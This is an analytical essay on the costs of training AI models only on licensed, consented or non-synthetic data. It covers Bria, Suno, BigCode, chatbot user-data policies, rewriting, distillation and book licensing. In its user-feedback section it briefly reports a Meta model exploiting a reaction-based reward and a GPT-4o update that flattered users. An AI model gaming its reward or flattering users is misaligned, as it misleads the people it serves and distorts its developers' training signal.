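Matching Stable Diffusion 2 has little value today. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gives image generators Elo scores based on blind votes between pairs of pictures. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 400-point lead wins about ten votes out of eleven. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1195 points, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had 548.

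Bria, an Israeli company, sells image generators trained on licensed pictures. The table compares its models with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and with Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, which was trained under a looser rule. The last column converts each model's score into its expected share of votes against the leader.

| Model | Released | Training images | Score | Expected votes against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
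| MAI-Image-2.6 | August 2026 | Web images, minus opt-outs, and some licensed images | 1148 | 43% |
| Bria's best-placed model | October 2025 | Licensed | 880 | 14% |
| Bria FIBO Lite | November 2025 | Licensed | 826 | 11% |
| Bria 3.2 | July 2025 | Licensed | 704 | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | Scraped from the web | 548 | 2% |

Comparing Bria with the leader exaggerates its lag, because Bria's best-placed model is eleven months older than the leader. A fairer measure is how much earlier its rivals reached the same score. FLUX.1 [pro] and Ideogram v2, both from August 2024, have 890 and 883 points, so Bria's model was about 14 months behind when it was released. Bria's July 2025 model was 20 months behind, level with an Amazon model from November 2023.

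Training data cannot account for all of the gap between Bria and its competitors. Bria's best score rose by 176 points in three months while the company used only licensed pictures, so better design or training probably explains much of the improvement. Bria also competes with companies that can spend far more on compute.

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what the missing pictures contribute. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two designs of image generator on ImageNet, a standard collection of a million labelled photographs. They trained one version of each design on all 1,000 categories and another on only the 131 categories of dogs and related animals. When tested on those animals, the restricted version drew the right animal 80 per cent of the time in the first design and 79 per cent in the second, against 82 and 83 per cent for the version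 trained on everything.

The larger loss was in variety, measured by how much of the range of real photographs a model can produce. It fell from 0.68 to 0.57 in one design and from 0.71 to 0.56 in the other. Realism fell in the first design but rose in the second. Pictures of trucks and furniture apparently help a model draw dogs in more settings and poses. The loss from licensing alone could be smaller, because a licence rule usually leaves some pictures of each subject, while this restriction removed most subjects entirely.

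MAI-Image-2.6 is close to the best image models despite limits on its training data, which shows how much the choice of rule matters. In its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), Microsoft reports training on more than a billion images and excluding paywalled sites, sites that opted out through robots.txt or similar controls, and data from its own users. It also says it checked robots.txt again when it took crawled material for training, which is stricter than following the file only at the time of the crawl.

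Its training data was gathered with weaker consent than Bria's. Microsoft uses the same crawler, Bingbot, to collect pictures for search and for training. A site that wants to appear in Bing but stay out of the training data can't just block the crawler, and has to use Microsoft's separate page tags.

### Adobe Firefly and its AI-generated images

Adobe owns a large stock image library and has promoted its Firefly generator as commercially safe and trained on that library, openly licensed work and public domain material. Artificial Analysis does not include Firefly in its ranking, so the ranking cannot show whether owning an archive has helped Adobe more than licensing has helped Bria.

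Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5 per cent of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some with Midjourney, a rival trained on scraped pictures. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe's library and licensed them like any others. Adobe replied that the images were a small share of the training data and had gone through moderation.

Adobe had permission from the people who uploaded the Midjourney images used to train Firefly, but the artists whose work trained Midjourney had not consented. These images made up five per cent of Firefly's training images, too small a share to suggest that Firefly depended on them, and Adobe could presumably have left them out with little effect on the model. CommonCanvas has the same consent problem because its captions came from a model trained on LAION. A developer that wants consent at every stage has to trace the models that produced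 its data as well as the people who supplied it.

### Video: the vendor's word

Moonvalley, a Los Angeles startup, released its video generator Marey in March 2025 with the film studio Asteria. Moonvalley says it trained Marey only on licensed, high-resolution footage, with no scraped content or user submissions. Some of the footage came from XTR, a documentary studio with the same founders as Asteria, according to PetaPixel's *This AI Video Generator Was Not Trained on Stolen Data* (2025). Moonvalley does not give the size of the training dataset in its description of the model.

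Naeem Talukdar, Moonvalley's chief executive, told VentureBeat that people had said it was technically infeasible to build a cutting-edge video model without scraped data, and that the company had proved them wrong. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Talukdar believes Moonvalley's model, Marey, is at least as good as existing models, but also notes that using only licensed sources makes the data less diverse.

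No blind comparison between Marey and its rivals appears to be public. *Marey by Moonvalley*, a hands-on review, found that the model could produce convincing images but lost detail as a shot went on. In one test, a cheering crowd in a bar turned into a smear of colour. The reviewer did not recommend Marey for cinematic realism. The review is weak evidence, since one person chose the prompts and knew which model made the clips, but it does not support the claim that Marey matches its rivals.

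Adobe also markets Firefly's video generator as trained entirely on licensed material, according to ETCentric's *Moonvalley and Asteria Unveil Cinematic GenVid Model Marey*. Neither company's statement shows how much a video developer loses by refusing scraped footage.

### Suno's switch to licensed music

Music offers the best evidence that a developer can change its rules on training data and keep its lead. Suno, whose software turns a written prompt into a complete song, has admitted in court that it downloaded audio from YouTube to train its earlier models. Warner sued, and under their 2025 settlement Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026).

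Suno released the replacement, v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired its older models. Jack Brody, the chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on user data and data licensed from its partners, which include Warner, BMG and Believe. The training data contains nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

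In November 2026, v6 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*. Evaluators for this ranking listen to two songs made from the same prompt without knowing which model made each.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 |
| Google's Lyria 3.5 | 1051 |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 |

A 42-point lead over Mureka means winning about 56 per cent of votes, and the margins of error of the two scores do not overlap. Suno also shows no sign of having lost ground when it changed its data. In September, the older Suno V5.5 was effectively tied with Mureka V9 on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, trailing by 6 points. On the later vocal ranking, v6 is 81 points ahead of the same Mureka model. The two rankings cover different kinds of music, so comparing them does not directly measure improvement.

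Two things complicate this result. The rivals may also use some licensed music, so the comparison may not be between one restricted model and several unrestricted ones. Suno also used preference data, which it collects by making two versions of each song and recording which one the user prefers. It presumably gathered much of this data while its older models were running, in which case v6 benefits indirectly from models trained on unlicensed recordings. A newcomer could license the same catalogue but would not have that data.

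Brody said that much of the models' improvement comes from research and tuning, not the training data. That fits the ranking, although Suno has an interest in saying so while Universal and Sony are still suing it over its past models. Outsiders cannot check his claim because, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much material they contained.

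Other licensed models come with better figures on their training data but weaker comparisons. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites MusicGen, an earlier model from Meta, as an example of good disclosure, with sources named for about 20,000 hours of licensed music. In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) list 806,284 files from the music library AudioSparx and about 473,000 Creative Commons recordings from Freesound, a sound-sharing site. They flagged Freesound recordings that seemed to contain music, had a detection company check them for copyrighted material, and removed what it found.

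Evans and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results in instrumental music and sound effects. But they compared their models only with Stability AI's earlier ones and with models whose parameters are public, so their tests don't show how Stable Audio 3 compares with Suno's or Google's models. They also found that more permitted data does not always improve a model. In their smallest models, training on sound effects made the music less coherent, so they finished training the music version on AudioSparx alone.

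Concentrated ownership of music rights probably helped Suno, because a single agreement with Warner gave it access to a large professional catalogue. Klay, another music company, has agreements with all three major labels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. But picture agencies also hold large archives, and Bria still trails. It may matter more that Suno was already a leader when it changed its training data, and that it kept its engineers, methods and user feedback.

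### Code and the custom of open licensing

Code is the clearest case where open licences are customary. In 2022 BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released *The Stack*, a 3-terabyte corpus of code under permissive licences, which let anyone reuse the code with few conditions beyond credit. BigCode kept a repository, the folder that holds a project's files, only if it had a clear permissive licence at the top level. Nguyen and colleagues call this a heuristic, because a project can contain someone else's library under stricter terms.

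BigCode also lets programmers withdraw their code. They submit a form with their GitHub username, and BigCode removes their repositories from the next version. Anyone who downloads the corpus has to agree to use the latest permitted version. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports only nine requests by the end of October 2022, covering 299 repositories. The licence filter had already excluded 161 of them, so BigCode removed the other 138.

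These removals are too small to weaken a model noticeably, but they give owners limited control. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that an opt-out applies to individual repositories, while open licences let other people copy the code elsewhere. Those copies can stay in the corpus, just as reprinted newspaper articles remain after robots.txt filtering.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes BigCode's next models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and a much larger corpus. If a repository had no recorded licence, BigCode's software searched its files for one. The team excluded code under restrictive licences but now accepted code with no licence at all. Such code is still under copyright, so StarCoder2 was not trained only on licensed material. This rule resembles an opt-out because BigCode used code whose owners had said nothing about permission.

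After deduplication, the new corpus had 548 GB of Java, up from 89 GB, and 354 GB of C++, up from 51 GB. Some of this growth came from a larger source archive and some from the looser licence rule. BigCode then filtered the corpus for quality, which, as with the Common Pile, removed much of the code that the licence rule allowed. Web-page code fell from 2,420 GB to 99 GB, partly because the team dropped pages with little visible text.

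StarCoder2's largest version beat other models of similar size and matched or beat Meta's CodeLlama-34B, which has more than twice as many parameters. DeepSeekCoder-33B was better at completing code in widely used languages, but StarCoder2 did better on mathematics, reasoning about code and several less common languages. The 7-billion-parameter version was weaker for its size, and BigCode could not explain why. Leaving out restrictively licensed code evidently did not stop BigCode from building a competitive model in 2024, but the result does not show what would have happened if it had also left out code without a licence.

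As of December 2026, no model trained only on permissively licensed code appears to have matched the leading coding models. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues still relied on the first version of The Stack and wrote that training a strong, open and legally cautious code model without it would be nearly impossible. Comma fell far behind Qwen3 8B in coding.

Restricting training to permissively licensed code may explain little of that gap. Leading developers now improve their models' coding through reinforcement learning. A developer limited to permissive code could do the same, since a model can be trained on new problems without copying existing programs. Training a large model this way, starting from permissively licensed code, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the restriction.

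## Refusing user conversations and AI-generated data

Suno rebuilt its music generator on licensed recordings but kept learning from its users' preferences. The makers of chatbots and coding tools similarly learn from their users, and they also train on large amounts of text written by AI models, known as synthetic data. A developer that refuses either source gives up data its rivals routinely use. This mostly affects post-training, though AI-written text now matters in pretraining too.

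### What people's use of a product supplies

One conversation can give a developer several kinds of training material. The request is a real task in the user's own words. If the user says the answer is wrong and explains why, the developer has a correction. In a coding tool, software can log whether the programmer accepts, changes or ignores a suggestion, without asking for a rating. Developers turn this material into examples for post-training or rewards for reinforcement learning.

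Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave an unusually detailed account in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and was handling more than 400 million requests a day. To train the model behind it, Cursor gave a reward of 0.75 for each suggestion the user accepted, −0.25 for each one the user rejected, and 0 when the model suggested nothing. If the user has a probability p of accepting a suggestion, showing it earns on average:

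0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it. After this training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If that increase is relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions from unwanted suggestions.

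Cursor's method needs users' reactions to the current model, because their opinions of an older model's suggestions are a poor guide to the quality of the new model's suggestions. The company took one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. A developer that refuses user data can pay testers to try each new version, but it can't replace their reactions with a purchased archive of reactions to other models.

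Feedback from users can also mislead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers trained a model to earn more "love" reactions. It received 28 per cent more in a live test, but they found that it could also exploit the reward in unwanted ways. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

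The same problem appears in a much smaller project. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe a Tamil and English model they trained from scratch. When they let the public try an early version, people upvoted fluent Tamil that was wrong.

### Who trains on conversations

Most large developers train on consumers' conversations by default but not on business customers' data. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* compares the consumer settings. The business policies below come from the companies' own terms and announcements, including OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. An API lets other companies' software use a model.

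| Company | Consumer conversations | Business and API customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them unless the user switches this off; never on Temporary Chats | Does not train on their data unless the organisation opts in |
| Google | Trains on them while "Keep Activity" is on, which is the default; human reviewers read some | Does not train on paid use of the Gemini API, but may train on free use |
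| Meta | Trains on them; US users cannot opt out, but UK and EU users can object | Promised not to train on prompts or answers when it previewed its Llama API in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user allows it in the settings; not on Incognito chats | Does not train on their data by default |

Meta also has its users' public posts and comments, which an ordinary chatbot company lacks. Meta (2025) announced that it would train on those of adults in the EU, along with their questions to its assistant.

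As with robots.txt, these defaults count silence as consent, but silence is weak evidence of what people want. Kantrowitz (2026), who writes about the technology industry for a living, admits in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* to having only just learned that the leading labs train on users' conversations. Many ordinary users probably don't know either. Switching the setting off also doesn't undo past training.

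### Anthropic's new terms and its later statement

Anthropic used to be the main exception. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) gave existing users of its Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to decide whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions. The change applied to new or resumed sessions. For users who agreed, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years. The change did not apply to customers under its commercial terms, including businesses, schools, governments and API users.

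*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's change to its policy on training with user chats as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Previously, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had enabled the setting. Its current policy, set out in *Is my data used for model training?* (Anthropic, 2026), allows training on conversations in two other cases. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic receives the whole conversation and may train on it. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules.

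A statement from September 2026 is hard to reconcile with this policy. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that colleagues there had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for work. Anthropic then announced that Claude had discovered the same enzyme system. Mestre worried that the company had trained later models on the team's research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biology team had no access to them.

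Two months earlier, the company had told European regulators and the public something different. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company used data from user interactions to train the model. According to the summary, Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions if the user reports feedback or otherwise allows it, and may also use data from its employees' work with internal models.

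The two can be reconciled if Anthropic meant only the Copenhagen team's transcripts, or only the model that did the biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data but doesn't mention user data, which would fit a narrower reading. But the statement, as quoted, names no version of Claude and makes no exception for users who had agreed to training. Taken literally, it contradicts the July summary. The summary is better evidence of the company's general practice, because EU law requires it and Anthropic wrote it before the dispute began, but it doesn't show whether the Copenhagen team's work reached any model.

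These summaries are hard to compare. OpenAI's equivalent, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), answers "No" on interactions with the model itself and "Yes" on the company's other services, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The two companies may have read the first question differently, since a new model has no public users before its release.

Neither summary gives the number of conversations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must disclose the type of user data, such as text or images, and describe the services it came from. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades 80 of these summaries, gives both companies a D+ for usefulness.

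### What refusing user data costs

No large developer appears to have published a comparison of the same model post-trained with and without user conversations. Antonio Pita, an AI specialist quoted in UOC's *Anthropic da un giro en la privacidad*, says that refusing user conversations meant competing at a disadvantage, and Jennifer King of Stanford told Kantrowitz that such data is "very valuable". Both opinions are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement. Cursor's figures compare a new model with an old one, so they don't show what the same effort would have achieved with paid testers. Meta's figure counts the reactions that the researchers had trained the model to attract.

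Anthropic's record is the best indirect evidence that doing without most consumer chats was a bearable disadvantage. On 5 August 2025, three weeks before it changed its terms, it released Claude Opus 4.1, which solved 74.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. Two days later OpenAI, which trained on consumers' chats by default, released GPT-5, which scored 74.9 per cent. Anthropic's refusal was only partial, because it already used conversations that people had rated or volunteered. But it had evidently kept up in coding, the first skill it named when it argued for the change. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the chats it didn't use would have put it ahead.

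A developer can also learn a lot from a few volunteers. Kumaresan and colleagues opened their early model to the public for four days in October 2026 and stored conversations only from visitors who ticked a consent box. They collected 534 messages in 220 sessions. In the first two days, about half the messages were greetings, small talk or questions about who the model was, and 45 per cent were in Tanglish (Tamil typed in Latin letters, often mixed with English). About two-thirds of the replies failed. Incoherent or irrelevant answers outnumbered factual errors by 205 to 45.

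The team redesigned its post-training to address these failures. On 100 new prompts, an AI judge preferred the released model to the early one by a net 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 14.5 to 45. The conversations account for only part of this gain, because the team also changed the training data mix and the training procedure. Its first attempt to repair the old model with new examples had failed.

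A developer needs far less user data to learn what people ask than to reward a model for each suggestion users accept. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts in reinforcement learning, and paid workers supplied the ratings. A developer with willing users could collect that many prompts by asking for them. Matching Cursor's constant stream of user reactions with volunteers would be much harder. Refusing user data therefore probably puts a developer furthest behind in products where success depends on timing and taste and no automatic test can provide the reward.

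### Why the author of synthetic text matters

The case against training on AI-written text depends on which model wrote it. If a developer's own model learned only from text the developer is allowed to use, and rewrites only such text, the rewriting requires no additional text from anyone, and the remaining worry is the quality of the result.

When a developer trains on text from a model that was itself trained on unlicensed work, it benefits indirectly from people's writing without their consent. Adobe's Firefly has the same problem with images, because its training data included some generated by Midjourney.

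Distilling a rival's model may also break an agreement with the rival. This objection concerns competition more than authors' rights. The rival's complaint is less sympathetic if it scraped the web itself, but the developer still accepted the terms when it opened an account.

Leading developers routinely train on AI-written text. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote training data for GPT-6 Astra, along with specialised internal and third-party models for subjects where data is scarce. Anthropic used synthetic data for Claude Opus 5, some of it from its own unreleased models. A developer that bans all such text gives up a method that both companies rely on.

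Kandpal and colleagues excluded AI-generated text from the Common Pile. Other groups had released AI-generated datasets under open licences, but the team was not sure that such licences were valid for the output of models trained on unlicensed text.

The team's reason doesn't apply to every model, however. Comma was trained only on openly licensed text, so a developer could use it to rewrite the Common Pile without raising the question that led to the ban. That option didn't exist when the team was collecting the data.

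The Common Pile also contains transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube videos, produced by Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on audio from the web. Whisper mostly writes down what the speaker said, so it adds much less of its own than a chatbot does. But a developer that wants consent at every stage would also have to consider Whisper's training data.

### Rewriting text that a developer may use

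Rewriting a corpus can let a model learn more from each token. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes using small models to rewrite web pages in formats such as questions and answers. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the resulting mixture needed only about 23 billion tokens to reach the score that a model trained on RedPajama, an open web corpus, reached after 180 billion.

RedPajama is only lightly filtered, so much of that gain might come from better selection. The advantage over Nemotron-Synth, a good corpus of rewritten text from Nvidia, was 2.7 times. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large gains.

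A result from the Chinese company Moonshot AI is more directly relevant to developers who have to repeat scarce text. For the technical report on its Kimi K2 model (2025), Moonshot trained on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested the resulting models on SimpleQA, the set of questions about obscure facts.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, ten passes | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version, ten passes | 27.4% |
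| Ten rewritten versions, one pass each | 28.9% |

Replacing the original with a single rewritten version produced about 70 per cent of the total gain, and using several different rewrites produced the rest. The model seems to have benefited more from clearer or more direct wording than from seeing each fact phrased ten ways. A developer limited to 460 billion openly licensed tokens could use this method instead of repeating its data as many times. For other corpora, however, Moonshot rewrote each text at most twice.

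*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious picture, based on more than 1,000 trained models. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. When the amount of data was large, models trained on a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast. Models trained only on model-written text in the style of a textbook had clearly higher loss in many subjects.

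Both studies found that a rewriter doesn't need to be large. In *BeyondWeb*, text quality improved as the rewriter grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, then levelled off towards 8 billion. Kang and colleagues likewise saw no consistent benefit above about 8 billion. Comma has 7 billion parameters, so it is big enough in principle, but it is weaker than the rewriters in these experiments. It has also had no post-training, so its developers would first have to teach it to follow instructions. No one appears to have tested it as a rewriter.

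Rewriting can present the facts in a corpus more clearly, but it cannot add facts that the corpus lacks, no matter how much compute a developer uses. It would therefore do little for the Common Pile's shortage of everyday writing.

Critics of synthetic data often cite model collapse, the tendency of models trained repeatedly on their own output to lose rare words and facts. King raised this worry with Kantrowitz. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024, in experiments that discarded most or all of the original data after the first generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers normally keep the old data and add to it. In their simplified mathematical model, the error after n rounds is n times the first-round error if new data replaces the old, but never more than about 1.64 times if all the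 data is kept. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse from a single round of rewritten text, but did see some with the textbook-style text. The risk of collapse therefore gives developers a good reason to keep human writing in the mixture, but it is a poor reason to refuse rewritten text.

### Text from models trained on unlicensed work

Pleias, which also made Common Corpus, went furthest in the other direction. Its SYNTH dataset, released in November 2025, expands about 58,700 Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 million exercises, explanations and other texts. These total about 75 billion tokens, or well over a million per article. Pleias trained two small models entirely on SYNTH, Baguettotron (321 million parameters) and Monad (56 million), using fewer than 200 billion training tokens for each. It reports that Baguettotron was the best model of its size on tests of general knowledge,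 school mathematics and answering questions from documents. Much of SYNTH consists of questions with worked answers, which resemble those tests, so the result probably overstates the model's broader ability.

Pleias used fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, to write the text. The sources are openly licensed, but Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training data. AIAL gives Baguettotron and Monad an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, the highest grades on its list. The grades reflect how well Pleias documented its data, not whether the people who wrote Qwen's training text consented to its use.

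MixtureVitae gives a rough idea of how much this kind of text helps. In the comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, it scored 6 points higher than the Common Pile's training mixture. If its AI-written text accounted for the whole difference, a developer limited to open sources would lose 6 points by refusing such text. The corpora differ in other ways, so the true loss is probably smaller.

Some kinds of language have hardly any human-written text. Kumaresan's team trained Agaram on about 1.35 billion tokens of Tamil in Latin letters, but people had written only about 20 million of them. The rest came from machine translation and AI-written conversations. If the team had refused all AI-generated text, it would have lost more than 98 per cent of its material in the style that visitors used most. It still limited translated text because translated instructions had made its first model worse.

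### How frontier models' text got into Agaram

The Agaram team let Claude, Codex, GPT and Gemini help plan the project, write code and invent users' questions, but not write the answers Agaram learned from. Open-weight models, mostly Google's Gemma-4-31B, wrote those answers. This avoided the closed services' terms but left the question of consent open, since Google doesn't disclose Gemma's full training data.

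Kumaresan and colleagues then audited the post-training data behind their early public model and found text from frontier models in two places. Codex had written the users' side of 1,056 conversations, which the rule allowed. But in a set of 122 fixed question-and-answer pairs about the model's identity, someone had rewritten 37 lines in a session with Claude, and some of those lines were answers. The team left all 122 pairs out of the released model's post-training.

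More such text had entered during the last stage of pretraining, which included Tamil versions of Alpaca and Orca, two public collections of instructions and answers that other people had made with frontier models. The released model was built on that pretrained base, so it still learned from frontier models' answers, even though its post-training data complies with the rule. The team had accepted any openly licensed dataset on Hugging Face, however it was produced, and checking licences cannot enforce a rule about who wrote the text.

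The team also read scanned books with two tools whose terms restrict training on their output. That output makes up 0.27 per cent of the tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 0.89 per cent in the last. The team asked both providers for permission, and neither had granted it by 26 October 2026. Leaving out so little text would hardly have harmed the model, which suggests that careful records would have been more useful here than the extra data.

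The Agaram team didn't train a second version on frontier models' answers, so its results can't show how much of a disadvantage its rule was. Checking Gemma's answers took work, and about 2 per cent of a sample contained real factual errors. Frontier models make errors too, so only the difference in error rates would count as a disadvantage.

### Distilling a rival's model

Leading companies forbid customers from using their models to build competitors. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its terms already prohibit this, and that it had limited Claude's help with developing frontier models. At first, users could not see some of those limits. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic made these limits visible within 48 hours, after strong criticism, and that users now see when a weaker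 model takes over.

Distillation can save time for a developer that is behind. In its report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. When trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so a rival's terms were not an issue, but a rival's outputs should work in much the same way if they include the full reasoning.

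A follower may need very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere trained another Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The model then answered 15 of the 30 questions in the same competition correctly, up from 8 before the training, and 17 when they made it produce longer reasoning.

These gains depend on the model's earlier training. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but gained little in factual accuracy. Similarly, after the Agaram team tripled the number of teacher-written conversations given to its first, weaker model, from 5,000 to 15,000, still only 8 of 100 replies were usable. The team later gave largely the same conversations to its new base model and to Google's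 much more heavily trained Gemma 4 E4B. The adapted Gemma gave usable replies to 34 of 50 everyday prompts, compared with 22 for the Agaram model. Distillation therefore helps most when a developer already has a strong pretrained model, and it cannot make up for leaving out a large part of the web.

The evidence that developers have actually caught up this way is weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. If the accusation is right, the companies thought the data was worth considerable trouble. The counts don't show how much their models improved, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

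A developer that refuses to break a rival's terms can instead train on the output of a model whose licence permits distillation. Google's terms forbid using Gemini to develop competing models, whereas the licence for DeepSeek's R1 explicitly allows distillation. The *s1* team first trained on Gemini's reasoning for 1,000 questions, then replaced it with R1's reasoning for the same questions and reported a better model.

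The main drawback is the wait for a good enough teacher model. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and OpenAI hid that model's full reasoning, so rivals couldn't have copied it directly anyway. A company that already leads loses almost nothing, because no rival has a better teacher. A developer that also rejects teachers trained on unlicensed text loses much more, since that rules out R1, Qwen and Gemma and leaves mainly its own models.

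## Replacing the missing data, and what replacement costs

AI rewriting adds no facts to a corpus, so a developer that has ruled out part of the web eventually needs new material. It can look for more openly licensed text, license archives, buy and scan books, or pay people to write. For mathematics and code, it can also build practice tasks that software marks. A hundred billion tokens of books would cost about $11 million to buy second-hand and about $5.4 billion to license, but buying second-hand copies doesn't involve the authors' consent.

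### More openly licensed text

Open text has no licence fee, so the main cost is the staff time to find, check and clean it. If the supply of open text doubles about every five years, as the dates in the Common Pile suggest, a corpus the size of the Common Pile gains roughly 70 billion tokens in the first year.

Libraries can add more text at once. In June 2025 Harvard University released *Institutional Books*, a collection of about 983,000 public domain volumes with 242 billion tokens, more than half as much text as the filtered Common Pile. Google had scanned the books years earlier, so much of the money had already been spent. But fewer than half the volumes are in English, some probably duplicate books in the Common Pile, and Harvard set its own terms of use. Old books also do little to fix the Common Pile's shortage of everyday modern writing.

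Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, suggest asking people to opt in. Volunteers already contribute to projects such as WildChat, which collects chatbot conversations, and Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects speech. But they create new material for a known purpose, whereas a general corpus would need blog posts and tutorials that people wrote years ago for other reasons. Most web pages don't record their author in machine-readable form, so a developer often wouldn't know whom to ask.

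### Licensing archives

News and forum archives cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year under a 2025 agreement. Nobody can work out a price per token from these reports, because they don't give token counts and some of the money pays for showing articles to users.

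Books have a clearer price. HarperCollins agreed to license selected older non-fiction titles to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, for $5,000 each, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). The agreement runs for three years, and authors who opt in receive half the fee.

Kandpal and Raffel take 70,000 words, or about 93,000 tokens, as the typical length of a novel. At HarperCollins's price, a book of that length costs about 5 cents a token. A hundred billion tokens would require 1.07 million such books and cost $5.4 billion for three years. If the books averaged 100,000 words, the cost would fall to $3.75 billion. A buyer of a million books might also get a discount, but no deal of that size has a published price.

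Meta's experience shows that money isn't the only obstacle to licensing books. The company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025). At $5,000 each, that would have paid for licences to 20,000 books, or less than 2 billion tokens. Some publishers ignored Meta's approach, and only one quoted a price. Individual authors generally held the AI training rights to their books, and no organisation could license those rights collectively. Meta gave up on licensing in spring 2023 and used LibGen, a library of pirated books.

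Anthropic made little effort to license books. In spring 2024 the head of its book project sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licensing, then let the conversations lapse, according to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge William Alsup, who decided much of the authors' case against the company in that order, thought Anthropic might have reached agreements if it had continued, since another technology company soon did with one publisher. Both companies' experiences are therefore weak evidence that licensing is impossible, because they stopped negotiating when they had a cheaper way to get the books.

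### Buying books and scanning them

Anthropic then bought print books in bulk, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in part in The E-Sylum's *AI Created by Destructive Digitization* (2026). Harici's *Project Panama*, also based on the Post's report, says the company wanted to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

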